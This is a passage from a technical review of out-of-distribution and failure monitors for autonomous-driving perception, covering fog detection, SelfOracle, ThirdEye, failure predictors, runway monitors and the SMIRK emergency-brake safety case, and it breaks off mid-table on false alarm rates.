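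| None | – | 26.1% | 16.8% |
| 0.005 | 0.605 | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.703 | 43.8% | 15.3% |
| 0.02 | 0.882 | 40.8% | 17.6% |

The lightest fog raised U3HS's false alarm rate from 26% to 45%, and denser fog did not raise it further. The monitor was close to guessing at exactly the strength where the rate was highest, even though it used features from the same network. Prior2Former was hardly affected. Light fog can therefore be harmless to one network and harmful to another, and a good mIoU does not rule out the harm. (U3HS's average precision fell less dramatically, from 55.8% to 51.7% in the lightest fog and to about 50% in the denser ones.)

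The averages also hide how fog's effect grows with distance. Most pixels in a street image show nearby road, buildings and vehicles, which fog barely affects. In the lightest fog, an object keeps 90% of its contrast at 20 metres but loses nearly 40% at 100 metres, roughly the stopping distance from 110 km/h. A pedestrian at that range covers too few pixels to change mIoU noticeably. Neither table reports the number of missed pedestrians, which a safety engineer would want to know first.

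Motion blur, another kind of image degradation, also provides a counterexample to the argument that small shifts do little harm. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested networks that build a map of the surroundings from several cameras. Motion blur significantly reduced their performance even though it barely changed the distribution of pixel values. This is evidence against judging harm by the size of a shift, but not against monitors that use features, since they might detect blur more readily than a count of pixel values does.

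### Features from foundation models

Keser and colleagues took their features from vision foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad image collections. Their monitor therefore needs no access to the perception model, which a supplier may keep secret. They tested four families: CLIP, which learns to match images with captions; DINO and DINOv2, which learn from images without labels; and Grounding DINO, which learns to find objects described in words.

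Their FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that the monitors classify as familiar. The table gives this share for one version from each of three families, all using a normalizing flow.

| Unfamiliar images | Grounding DINO (SwinB) | CLIP (RN50x64) | DINOv2 (ViT-G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light artificial fog | 36% | 67% | 83% |
| Dense artificial fog | 0% | 21% | 54% |
| Artificial lens flare | 5% | 47% | 80% |
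| Artificial drops on the lens | 0% | 4% | 35% |
| Real fog | 8% | 4% | 46% |
| Real night | 2% | 23% | 31% |
| Real rain | 35% | 22% | 58% |
| Real snow | 4% | 3% | 28% |

The monitor that used Grounding DINO features with a flow had the best overall results, but it accepted more than a third of the images with light fog. When a Gaussian mixture replaced the flow, the monitor accepted 79% of them.

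Keser and colleagues label their fog strengths 0.05 and 0.2, ten times the lightest and densest levels in Schmidt and colleagues' tests. Both used Foggy Cityscapes, so these may well be the same images with different labels. If so, the difficulty of the task explains only part of the poor result for Schmidt and colleagues' monitor, which reached an AUROC of 0.68 on the light fog, compared with 0.86 for Grounding DINO with a flow.

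The artificial rain images show drops on the lens, which blur and distort parts of the picture, while the real ones, from ACDC, mostly show wet streets after rain, when the air and the lens can be clear. Grounding DINO detected all the images with drops but missed 35% of those with wet streets. A wet street differs less from the training images, but it can still matter for driving because reflections resemble objects and hide lane markings. CLIP did better on wet streets, and with a different density score it missed only 14% of them. But choosing the best combination of model and density score for each condition requires test images of that condition.

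DINOv2 had the worst results of the three, although DINOv2 models had been among the most accurate in the BRAVO segmentation challenge. One possible explanation is that features which change little with the weather help a network label a foggy street but make the fog itself hard to detect. Another is that the weather was not new to DINOv2, since Keser and colleagues note that its pretraining data include Cityscapes and ACDC.

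Scores from a segmentation network's own outputs did poorly in the same study. On dense fog, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.49 and entropy 0.64. A score based on the network's gradients, which measure how strongly its weights would have to change for a given image, reached 0.98 on dense fog but only 0.45 on artificial objects. Foundation models were not always necessary. With a flow, a ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet reached 0.93 on dense fog, against 0.86 for CLIP's network of the same type. The broader pretraining helped more with new objects.

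Those object results may not reflect obstacle detection. Grounding DINO with a flow, which gives each image a single score, separated Lost and Found images from Cityscapes with an AUROC of 0.95. But *Segmenting Known Objects and Unseen Unknowns without Prior Knowledge* points out that the Lost and Found obstacles were placed in unusual locations, so the whole scenes differ from Cityscapes. The monitor might have flagged many of the same streets without any obstacles. A control set of the same places without obstacles would show whether it did.

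### The weather or the camera

ACDC provides a similar control for weather. It contains 4,006 images, and each one taken in bad conditions has a matching image taken at the same place in clear conditions. The two research groups used these clear-condition images differently.

Schmidt and colleagues treated only Cityscapes as in-distribution. Their monitor separated ACDC's bad-weather images from Cityscapes almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. But ACDC also has different streets and a different camera, and either difference could have triggered the monitor. It might have flagged ACDC's clear-weather images of the same scenes just as readily.

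Their other results make this plausible. The monitor also scored 0.999 on A2D2, which consists largely of ordinary German street scenes, so it flagged a minor change of setting as reliably as snow and darkness. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that differences between cameras explain why Rainy Cityscapes, made from Cityscapes photographs, was slightly harder to detect than the other sets. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) found that photographing the same samples under different lighting and camera settings produced significant covariate shifts, on which leading OOD detectors faltered.

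According to the appendix of their extended version, Keser and colleagues used clear ACDC images both to fit the monitor and as the familiar test set, though the conference version can be read as if Cityscapes were the reference. The camera and places are therefore largely the same in the familiar and unfamiliar images, so an alarm is much more likely to reflect the weather. In this fairer comparison, Grounding DINO with a flow had an AUROC of 0.98 for fog, 0.99 for night and snow, and 0.89 for rain.

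These figures show that a monitor can detect strong real weather without the help of a different camera. They also suggest that wet streets are harder to detect than a near-perfect average over ACDC implies. They do not show how much of Schmidt and colleagues' 0.999 came from the camera, since the networks and scores also differ. This matters to a carmaker because the camera in a production car is known in advance and stays the same from day to day. A monitor that mainly responds to an unfamiliar camera would therefore rarely raise an alarm when the weather changed.

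### Rejecting unfamiliar images

Keser and colleagues also tested whether unfamiliar images are the ones a perception model gets wrong. They took three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and ran them on Indian street scenes. They then used Grounding DINO with a flow to rank the images by familiarity, and kept only the most familiar ones.

| Indian images kept | mIoU, ResNet-50 | mIoU, ResNet-101 | mIoU, MobileNetV3 |
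|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6% | 45.9% | 34.2% |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.7% | 46.8% | 35.4% |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.9% | 48.4% | 36.6% |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.4% | 50.5% | 38.4% |

Accuracy rose at every step for all three networks, so the score contains some information about errors, even though the monitor never examined the networks. But discarding three quarters of the images raised the mIoU of the ResNet-50 network by only less than six points, and its mIoU on the remaining quarter was still far below the 75% or more that such networks typically reach on Cityscapes. Part of the gain may also come from a different mix of classes in the remaining images.

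A car could not use these filters in their current form. They keep a fixed share of the Indian images, but a car's threshold has to be set on familiar data. At the threshold that accepts 95% of Cityscapes images, the same monitor rejected practically every Indian image, so a car with that setting could not use its camera in India. Henriksson and colleagues similarly had to discard almost all pixels of American scenes to meet their accuracy target.

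Keser and colleagues acknowledge that removing an image from the test amounts to assuming a perfectly reliable handover to a perfectly reliable backup driver. They mention stopping the car or consulting a slower, more capable model as alternatives but test neither.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle. On a data-centre graphics card, the SwinB version of Grounding DINO processed 16 full-size images a second, and the RN50x64 version of CLIP processed 31. A car's computer has less processing power to spare, but Keser and colleagues point out that the monitor could check every few frames or use smaller images.

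### Dead pixels, dirty lenses and other families of detectors

Schmidt and colleagues also simulated sensor faults with random noise and white boxes of different sizes. Detection improved as the faults grew. They studied only boxes covering 0.7% to 11.9% of the image because the monitor did not reliably detect smaller ones. On a Cityscapes photograph, 0.7% is nearly 15,000 pixels, several times the area of a distant pedestrian, so a patch of dirt could hide that pedestrian without triggering an alarm.

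Huber's *On the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Camera-based Systems* reports experiments from Johannes Kepler University Linz with a wider range of camera problems, including ageing image sensors, dirty lenses, bad weather and motion blur. All the leading detectors tested showed weaknesses. Even changes to single pixels, which imitate the gradual ageing of a sensor, could noticeably alter their performance. This failure differs from missing a white box, because a dead pixel is almost always harmless and a useful monitor should ignore it.

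A benchmark presented at the software-testing conference AST 2026 compared nine detectors from four families on simulated and real driving images. Two families use the density and distance scores explained above. The third, reconstruction-based detectors, uses a network trained to compress and rebuild familiar images, and takes the error in the rebuilt image as the score (*Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image*, 2024). The fourth uses generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce realistic images while another learns to tell them from real ones.

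The researchers altered the images with three weather effects and four adversarial attacks, which are small pixel changes calculated to mislead a network. Distance-based detectors had the best and most consistent results, with density-based ones close behind. Results for the other two families varied more. This ranking supports the general approach of both Schmidt's and Keser's groups, but it does not show how weak a shift the best family can detect.

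A stronger test would vary several disturbances in small steps and record, for each image, the monitor's score and the objects the perception model missed. Suitable images are becoming available. *DRIVE-C* (2026) pairs clean driving clips with copies degraded in controlled ways, so researchers can compare a model's output on the two versions.

### Pooling frames

A car does not have to decide from one image, since fog usually lasts for minutes and a camera takes many frames a second. Suppose, as in the worked example for AUROC, that clear and foggy scores follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means that differ by d. Adding up n independent scores increases the difference between the means to nd. The random variation partly cancels, so the standard deviation grows only to √n. The separation, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

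nd / √n = d√n.

Schmidt and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.678 for the lightest fog, which corresponds to a separation of d = 0.65. At that separation, this simple model predicts an FPR95 of 84%, the same as the reported figure. With 36 independent frames, the separation would be 3.9 and the FPR95 about 1%, so a monitor that is nearly useless on one image could work well on a group of frames. The overlap bound still holds for each frame, but the bound for a group is much looser.

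Consecutive frames are far from independent. At 16 frames a second and 50 km/h, a car moves less than a metre between frames, and the camera records nearly the same street again. If a pale building makes one clear frame look foggy, it will do the same in the next. When every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the separation is

d · √( n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ),

which never exceeds d/√ρ, however many frames the monitor pools. The table applies both formulas to the lightest fog, with ρ = 0.5 as an arbitrary example.

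| Frames pooled | FPR95, independent frames | FPR95, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 84% |
| 4 | 63% | 79% |
| 16 | 17% | 77% |
| 36 | 1% | 77% |

In real driving, the correlation between frames fades as the street changes, so frames taken farther apart add more information. If the scene takes about five seconds to change enough, collecting 36 nearly independent frames takes three minutes, during which a car at 50 km/h covers 2.5 km. This could be acceptable for haze that thickens over an hour, but it is much too slow for a fog bank on a motorway. Some influences, such as low winter sun or a slightly dirty windscreen, also persist for the whole drive, and pooling cannot average them out. Schmidt and colleagues leave the use of successive frames to future work, so they did not measure how much pooling helps on foggy video.

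## Whether alarms coincide with errors: SelfOracle and monitors of perception failure

An alarm in fog helps only if the car is about to make a mistake that matters. The fog studies compared alarms mainly with a network's average accuracy, which is a poor predictor of whether the network will err at a particular moment. In a simulator, researchers can let the car drive on until it crashes and then check whether the alarm came first. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) tested SelfOracle this way. SelfOracle monitors cars that steer by camera and is meant to raise an alarm several seconds before the car hits something or leaves the road.

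The evaluation of SelfOracle used crashes as its measure of failure because it is hard to mark a steering angle as right or wrong. A network can steer differently from a human and still drive well, and a series of small steering errors can take the car off the road.

### Rebuilding the camera image

SelfOracle is a reconstruction-based detector, built around an autoencoder that turns an image x into a short code and back into an image x′. The error is the average squared difference over all W × H pixels and C colour channels:

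e = (1 / WHC) · Σ (x − x′)².

The code is too short to hold every detail, so the autoencoder relies on what its training images have in common. Stocco and colleagues trained it only on sunny drives, so it rebuilds sunny roads well, but its reconstruction error rises on snowy ones.

SelfOracle sets its threshold by fitting a gamma distribution, a skewed bell curve for positive numbers, to the errors from sunny driving. The threshold is the value that an error drawn from this distribution exceeds with a chosen probability ε. In the paper's example, the shape parameter is 15, which puts the threshold at 1.46 times the average error for ε = 5% and 1.70 times for ε = 1%. Counting large errors in the data would not work for very low false alarm rates. If a developer wants one false alarm in 10,000 images, the sunny data may contain no errors that large, and the count would wrongly give a rate of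 zero. SelfOracle also averages the error over several frames so that one odd image doesn't trigger an alarm.

### Seventy-two simulated drives

The tests combined three steering networks, three tracks and eight conditions in the Udacity driving simulator, at up to 30 mph. One condition was the familiar sunshine, and the others were rain, snow, fog, a day-night cycle, and that cycle combined with each kind of weather. The effects grew and faded over about a minute.

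In the preprint of *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019), an alarm counted as a correct prediction only if it fell within a window of about three seconds that ended at least four seconds before the failure. The preprint lists results under this criterion for the best autoencoder.

| Chosen ε | Failures predicted | False alarms in sunshine | False alarms in altered conditions | Alarms in altered conditions that preceded a failure |
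|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32% |

The preprint's introduction pairs the 77% with a false alarm rate of 1%, but the results table gives 4.6%. With three-second windows, that is roughly one false alarm a minute on a sunny road of the kind the network was trained on. The stricter threshold reduces this to about one every 25 minutes, but SelfOracle then misses 44% of the failures.

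Another version of SelfOracle predicts each image from the ones before it. It separated the windows before a failure from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.915, close to the 0.924 of the version in the table. But the rule for setting the threshold put it far too high, so at ε = 5% this version predicted only 10% of the failures despite its good AUROC.

The often-quoted warning time of six seconds is also hard to interpret. SelfOracle's predictions hardly got worse as the required warning time grew, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that the tracks may be partly responsible, since the weather on them worsens smoothly. Rain heavy enough to cause a crash has usually been falling for a while, so SelfOracle may be detecting the rain rather than anything specific to the coming crash. The researchers scored recordings after the drives, and no car slowed or stopped in response to an alarm,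 so the tests do not show how many crashes SelfOracle would have prevented.

### Faulty networks in familiar weather

SelfOracle examines only the camera image, so it cannot directly detect a fault in the steering network. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) instead uses attention maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences the steering angle. The influential pixels lie mostly along the lane markings in normal driving, but many lie in the background before a failure. ThirdEye reduces these maps to a score, for example by measuring how much they change from frame to frame. The paper reports that the method predicted up to 98% of failures, up to three seconds ahead.

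Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, retested both monitors on 265 failures and compared them with dropout and ensembles. A steering network outputs a number, so the uncertainty estimate is the variance of the predicted angles. The table shows averages over warning times of one, two and three seconds.

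| Monitor | Failures predicted: severe weather or darkness | Milder weather | Faulty networks, sunshine | Correct alarms, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 95% | 84% | 57% | 60% |
| ThirdEye | 94% | 75% | 95% | 24% |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 96% | 83% | 95% | 37% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 89% | 92% | 78% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 90% | 93% | 96% |

SelfOracle did well in severe weather but less well in milder weather, where it predicted only 62% of failures three seconds ahead. It was weakest with faulty networks, where the weather and the road are completely familiar. It still predicted 57% of these failures, which is more than one might expect from a monitor that uses no information about the network. It predicted 82% of them one second ahead but only 41% three seconds ahead, probably because just before a car leaves the road, its camera already films the road from an unusual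 position.

The ensembles may have benefited from the same effect. Grewal and colleagues built them from newly trained, healthy networks and apparently ran them on existing recordings of other networks' drives. The healthy networks may have disagreed because the car was already off course rather than because they detected the fault. Each monitor also used the threshold that worked best for it in these tests.

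Still, the ensembles did far better here than on the obstacle benchmarks, where one ensemble had an average precision of 1%. Five networks also took only 2.5 milliseconds per image, but these steering networks are much smaller than a modern perception model.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

A faulty network in sunshine is an extreme case of a more general problem. Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs it handles correctly,

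D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the right answer. On their view, a monitor should flag everything outside this set. Two networks trained on the same images share a training distribution but have different scopes, so they need different alarms. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, likewise tie the definition to the deployed model and not to the cause of the shift.

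To test how much the distinction matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, which accepts every familiar image and rejects every unfamiliar one. They paired each of three familiar datasets with nine unfamiliar ones and used two networks, for 54 cases. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or pixelated versions of familiar ones, the detector missed a larger share of the errors and rejected many altered images that the classifier had got right.

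The brightened photographs described earlier show why. The classifier was 94% accurate on the originals and 55% accurate after strong brightening, so it makes about 6 errors per 100 originals and 45 per 100 brightened images. In an equal mix of the two, a perfect detector of brightening catches 45 of these 51 errors, or 88%, and more than half of its alarms are unnecessary. Such a detector helps less when the shift is smaller. With slight brightening, where accuracy was 80%, it catches only about three quarters of the errors, and four in five alarms are unnecessary.

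The choice of target also changed which real monitors looked best. Of the six that Guérin and colleagues compared, Outside-the-Box caught the most errors but was not the best at catching unfamiliar images. It records the range of each feature over the training images and flags anything outside those ranges. When they first removed the training images that the classifier got wrong, the share of errors the monitor caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of its alarms that were correct stayed at 68%.

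### A four-cell example

Benchmarks contain far more unfamiliar images than an ordinary drive does. In an invented example where such images are rare, a car records 100,000 frames, of which 1,000 are unfamiliar. The perception model makes errors on 2% of the familiar frames and 40% of the unfamiliar ones. The detector has an AUROC of 0.98, and its threshold flags 5% of familiar and 91% of unfamiliar frames, as in the worked example for AUROC. Assume that within each group, the detector is no more likely to flag errors than correct outputs.

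| Invented counts | Model correct | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 97,020 frames, 4,851 flagged | 1,980 frames, 99 flagged |
| Unfamiliar | 600 frames, 546 flagged | 400 frames, 364 flagged |

The detector catches 463 of the 2,380 errors (19%), and only 8% of its alarms coincide with an error. A perfect OOD detector would catch fewer errors (400), because it would miss the 99 that the imperfect one catches by accident.

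In general, if a share u of the frames is unfamiliar, and the model errs on a share e_u of those and e_f of the familiar ones, a perfect OOD detector catches

u·e_u / (u·e_u + (1 − u)·e_f)

of all errors. With u = 1%, this is 17%. In a benchmark where half of the images are unfamiliar, the same formula gives 95%. The model and the detector are the same in both cases, and only the mix of images has changed.

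This is a strong argument against judging a monitor by AUROC alone, but OOD detection can still be useful. Counting frames is a crude way to measure harm, because a pedestrian missed in one familiar frame may be detected in the next, whereas fog can hide the same pedestrian for many frames in a row. Developers can also measure the error rate on familiar inputs before they release a car and decide whether it is acceptable, but they can't do this for conditions they have no data on. An alarm that reliably detected those conditions would be valuable even if most errors happened in other conditions.

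### Predicting missed people

The most direct way to build an error alarm is to train it on errors. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, an early example from 2019, trained a second network to predict a steering network's error from maps of influential pixels, and found these maps more useful than the camera images.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) applied the idea to object detectors that miss people. The system monitors YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, using DINO, one of the pretrained networks that also supplied features for the fog monitors. A small added network turns each model's features into a vector of 64 numbers and computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Zimmermann and colleagues trained it on everyday photographs of people from COCO, each labelled "unsafe" if YOLOv8 had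 missed at least one person and "safe" otherwise. Training reduces the angle for safe images and increases it for unsafe ones, so a large angle serves as the alarm.

The threshold was set so that the system wrongly rejects 5% of safe images. On new COCO photographs, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of all people and 84.5% of the people in images that the system accepted. The rate is higher for accepted images because the system withholds those in which YOLOv8 has probably missed someone, not because it finds more people. A car would still need a safe response to the withheld images.

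Three familiarity detectors in the same test barely helped, with 65% to 66% of people found in the images they accepted. Their AUROC for telling unsafe images from safe ones was between 0.52 and 0.55, close to guessing, compared with 0.93 for the trained predictor. This is what we would expect from Guérin and colleagues' argument, because a person who is small or half hidden is easy to miss but not unusual in a photograph.

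The comparison is uneven, because the familiarity detectors had no examples of failures to learn from. A fairer comparison is with a network trained on the same labels using only DINO's features. It reached only 69%, so information about the picture's content was not enough without information about how YOLOv8 had processed it.

### Three monitors on a runway

Dario and colleagues compared a monitor of this broader kind with two others on the runway images described earlier. An ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the written description of a landing approach. An OOD monitor checked the four image properties, such as brightness. A model-scope monitor examined the runway detector's internal features. Like Outside-the-Box, it recorded the ranges of these features for correct detections in training and flagged values outside them. Unlike Zimmermann and colleagues'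 predictor, it needed no examples of failures.

The detector erred on about 20% of 2,212 ordinary test images. The table gives the share of all images that each monitor rejected and the share of errors it caught, both calculated from the published rates.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | 20% | 23% |
| OOD | 19% | 20% |
| Model scope | 11% | 20% |
| ODD and model scope | 28% | 37% |
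| All three | 41% | 48% |

A monitor that rejected a fifth of the images at random would also catch about a fifth of the errors. The OOD monitor was therefore no better than chance at finding errors on ordinary images, and the ODD monitor was hardly better. The model-scope monitor caught errors at nearly twice the rate of random rejection. Together, the three monitors, which Dario and colleagues stress are complementary, caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected 31 correctly handled images in every 100. Much of the combination's gain over a single monitor came from rejecting more images.

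A more complex OOD monitor might help more. For example, Keser and colleagues filtered Indian street scenes and got a modest but consistent gain in accuracy.

### Failures that nobody has collected

Failure predictors are also limited by their training distribution. Developers can label an error only if they have the image on which it occurred, so a predictor learns the failures they already know about. In conditions nobody recorded, the perception model and its failure predictor may both be wrong.

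Zimmermann and colleagues claim some built-in protection against this. They argue that if an image is new to YOLOv8 or DINO, the two vectors should point in unrelated directions. The cosine between two random vectors of 64 numbers is usually within about 0.25 of zero, and the system accepts an image only if the cosine is above 0.843, so random vectors would almost always raise an alarm. But an unfamiliar image doesn't have to produce random vectors, and one that resembles the training data will probably produce features similar to those of the training images.

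They tested this on six kinds of images held out from training and kept the threshold from COCO. The table shows the share of people YOLOv8 found in all images and in those each monitor accepted.

| Test images | No monitor | Failure predictor | Best familiarity detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar photographs | 64% | 85% | 66% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66% | 71% | 68% |
| Sketches | 25% | 30% | 34% |
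| Handmade figures | 32% | 37% | 39% |
| Average of all six new kinds | 29% | 34% | 33% |

The paper's conclusion gives about 85% for both familiar and new images, but its results average 34% on the new ones. YOLOv8 still missed about two thirds of the people in the images that the system accepted from these six groups. The AUROC fell less steeply, from 0.93 to 0.80, so the predictor could still rank images fairly well, but the threshold from familiar images was evidently too lenient for the new ones.

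The predictor cut the share of people missed in accepted images by 57% on familiar photographs, but by only 16% in bad weather. No familiarity detector did as well in bad weather, so the held-out test does not favour a return to OOD detection. The best familiarity detector did better than the predictor on sketches and handmade figures, which look least like ordinary photographs, but these matter little for driving, unlike bad weather.

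Dario and colleagues' model-scope monitor also weakened on images unlike its training data. Under the strongest artificial noise, the runway detector erred on 82% of images. The monitor rejected 13% of the images but caught only 6% of the errors, which is worse than rejecting the same number of images at random. A likely reason is that the monitor examines the features of boxes the detector has drawn. If the detector misses a runway or pedestrian and draws no box, the monitor may have nothing to examine. The simple OOD monitor rejected all of these noisy images.

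Dario and colleagues therefore recommend running the monitors in sequence. The OOD monitor first removes clearly abnormal images, and the model-scope monitor then checks the rest for errors. This makes sense for heavy noise or dense fog, but it is less convincing for a moderate shift that harms the detector without changing the image's general properties much. For every 100 images with medium frosted-glass blur, the detector erred on 39. The two monitors together caught 11 of those errors, missed 28, and rejected 21 images that the detector had handled correctly.

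## A pedestrian emergency brake whose safety case relies on a detector: SMIRK

Before a carmaker can rely on a monitor, it has to make a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the whole car is acceptably safe with that monitor in it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency brake. SMIRK's out-of-distribution detector is an autoencoder, like the one SelfOracle used in the simulated drives.

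SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. Its ODD is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings, in clear daylight and with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, standing still or moving in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. Even for these conditions, the safety case needed 34 pieces of documentation and evidence.

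### A detector that can only veto

The out-of-distribution detector, an autoencoder, is one of the last checks before SMIRK brakes. First, the radar must report an object that the car would hit within four seconds. SMIRK then sends the latest camera image to YOLOv5, an object detector trained to find pedestrians. If YOLOv5 finds one, the autoencoder checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and a set of simple rules checks for physically implausible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. SMIRK brakes only if every check passes.

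An alarm from the detector therefore cancels braking, the reverse of the fallback one would expect from a car in an unfamiliar scene. The detector is there to prevent "ghost braking", which is braking for something that isn't a pedestrian. This role follows from the hazard analysis, in which Borg and colleagues compared ghost braking with missing a pedestrian. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easy for the driver to control, since the driver can still brake. They rated ghost braking as very hard to control because the driver has no chance to counteract it.

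It cannot help with a pedestrian for whom YOLOv5 draws no box.

### Three people and a cylinder

The simulator offered eight human figures and five geometric shapes, which Borg and colleagues divided among three sets of images.

- Development: two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, and a cylinder
- Internal test: another man and woman in such clothes, a sphere and a cone
- Final verification: a woman in business clothes, a child, a male road worker, a cube and a pyramid

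The autoencoder compresses the image of a suspected pedestrian by about 97%, and the detector raises an alarm if the mean squared error of the rebuilt image exceeds 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this threshold corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 6% of the brightness range. It rejects roughly as many validation images as there were outliers in the validation set, so the developers used a known kind of outlier, the cylinder, to set it.

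SMIRK's developers first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone on the road changed the total reconstruction error too little for the cone to be detected. The final version examines only the contents of YOLOv5's bounding box, stretched to the average proportions of a pedestrian. It is inactive for objects closer than 10 metres, where it could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people.

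Across the two test sets, YOLOv5 mistook a shape for a pedestrian in about 1,100 images, roughly one in nine of those without a person. The out-of-distribution detector rejected all of these false pedestrians. The table shows how it affected results for the main requirements on the verification images. A false detection is a box that overlaps a real pedestrian too little or not at all.

| Requirement | Limit | YOLOv5 alone | With detector |
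|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK needs the detector to meet the first requirement, but with it fails the third as originally written. The third requirement allows at most 1% of sequences to have more than one miss, and 2.3% did. Borg and colleagues compare the 2.3% with a limit of 3% instead, and conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements.

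### The cone and the road worker

All five shapes are far inputs by any ordinary standard, since a cone or a cube has no head, limbs or clothes. YOLOv5 still sometimes mistook them for people, so they were a fair test of whether the out-of-distribution detector could correct that particular mistake. They provide little evidence about objects that closely resemble a pedestrian, such as a shop mannequin, a life-size poster of a person, or a kangaroo. Borg and colleagues name an animal as a possible cause of ghost braking, but they did not test one. Even if the four shapes in the test sets were a random sample of everything YOLOv5 might mistake for a person, an out-of-distribution detector that misses half of all such things would catch all four about 6% of the time.

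*Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles Through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring* (Chen and Wang, 2025), a master's thesis supervised at Volvo Cars, also relied on easy outliers. Its monitor measures distances between a YOLOv5 network's features, and it picked out irrelevant pictures of animals among simulated street scenes.

The near-distribution inputs in SMIRK's tests were people. None of the three human figures in the verification set were in the autoencoder's training data, but it should have accepted all of them. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows how many correct detections it rejected.

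| Figure | Correct detections by YOLOv5 | Rejected by the detector | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 67,495 | 13 | 0.02% |
| Child | 63,408 | 203 | 0.3% |
| Road worker | 67,555 | 2,546 | 3.8% |

The road worker accounts for 92% of the detections that SMIRK lost because its out-of-distribution detector rejected them. Borg and colleagues do not discuss why, but the autoencoder was trained only on adults in casual and business clothes, and work clothes are the obvious difference. Road workers are part of SMIRK's ODD, and they are especially likely to be standing on a road.

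All the rejections occurred within 50 metres. Each pedestrian figure went through the same 616 scenarios, so about a third of the 92,592 images at that range should show the road worker. On that estimate, SMIRK missed the worker in about 8% of those images, which is above the 7% limit. This is not formally a violation, because the limit applies to all pedestrians together, but SMIRK is also required to identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance. Borg and colleagues checked the limit separately for children, whom they considered the most troublesome group, and found a miss rate of 0.8%.

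SMIRK also keeps an object rejected once the detector has rejected it, whatever later frames show. This rule is workable because SMIRK's world contains only one object at a time, and it prevents a rejected cone from triggering the brakes in a later frame. But a person rejected in the first frame cannot trigger them either, even a tenth of a second later. At 70 km/h, the car reaches the four-second limit about 78 metres from a standing pedestrian, a distance at which the detector rejected nobody. Below 45 km/h, or when somebody steps out late, the first check happens within 50 metres, where the detector did reject people.

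The tests of the complete system did not reveal the problem. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians and never braked for a shape. Two of the pedestrian scenarios ended in a collision because the person was too close. SMIRK also passed when the researchers repeated the scenarios with slightly different numbers. Eight of these repeated runs involved the road worker. If SMIRK had an 8% chance of rejecting the worker in each run, it would still pass all eight about half the time.

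### What the safety case claims

The safety case cites the detector as the evidence that SMIRK rejects false pedestrians unlike its training data. It also cites the detector to support the claim that SMIRK, once in use, responds acceptably to erroneous inputs, which means leaving control of the car to the driver.

This argument is reasonable for ghost braking within the simulator, but much weaker for an unfamiliar-looking person. It relies on the driver still being able to brake, yet an emergency brake matters most when the driver has not noticed the pedestrian. SMIRK also has no user interface, so the driver would not know that the detector had cancelled the braking. The argument would fail altogether in a driverless car.

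The safety case also excludes people sitting or lying on the road, and any conditions other than clear daylight. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated scenes hardly vary apart from moving clouds, and contain only what a script puts there. They also found it especially hard to collect realistic examples of things that are not pedestrians from the simulator, and a test of this detector needs those examples most.

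### False alarms per hour

SMIRK consults its detector only when a collision seems imminent. Most of the monitors in the earlier studies score every frame, and for them even a low false alarm rate is a problem. A camera that takes 10 frames a second produces 36,000 an hour. With a threshold that rejects 5% of familiar frames, the monitor raises

0.05 · 36,000 = 1,800

false alarms an hour. If the developer wants at most one in 100 hours, and frames are independent, the rate per frame has to be

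1 / (100 · 36,000) ≈ 0.00000028,

or about 3 in 10 million.

The developer can reach that rate by moving the threshold, but the monitor then also accepts more unfamiliar frames. The next table extends the worked example for AUROC to stricter thresholds, where d is again the shift of the unfamiliar group. The last three columns give the share of unfamiliar frames that the monitor accepts.

| False alarms | Familiar frames rejected | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 4 |
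|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 an hour | 5% | 74% | 36% | 1% |
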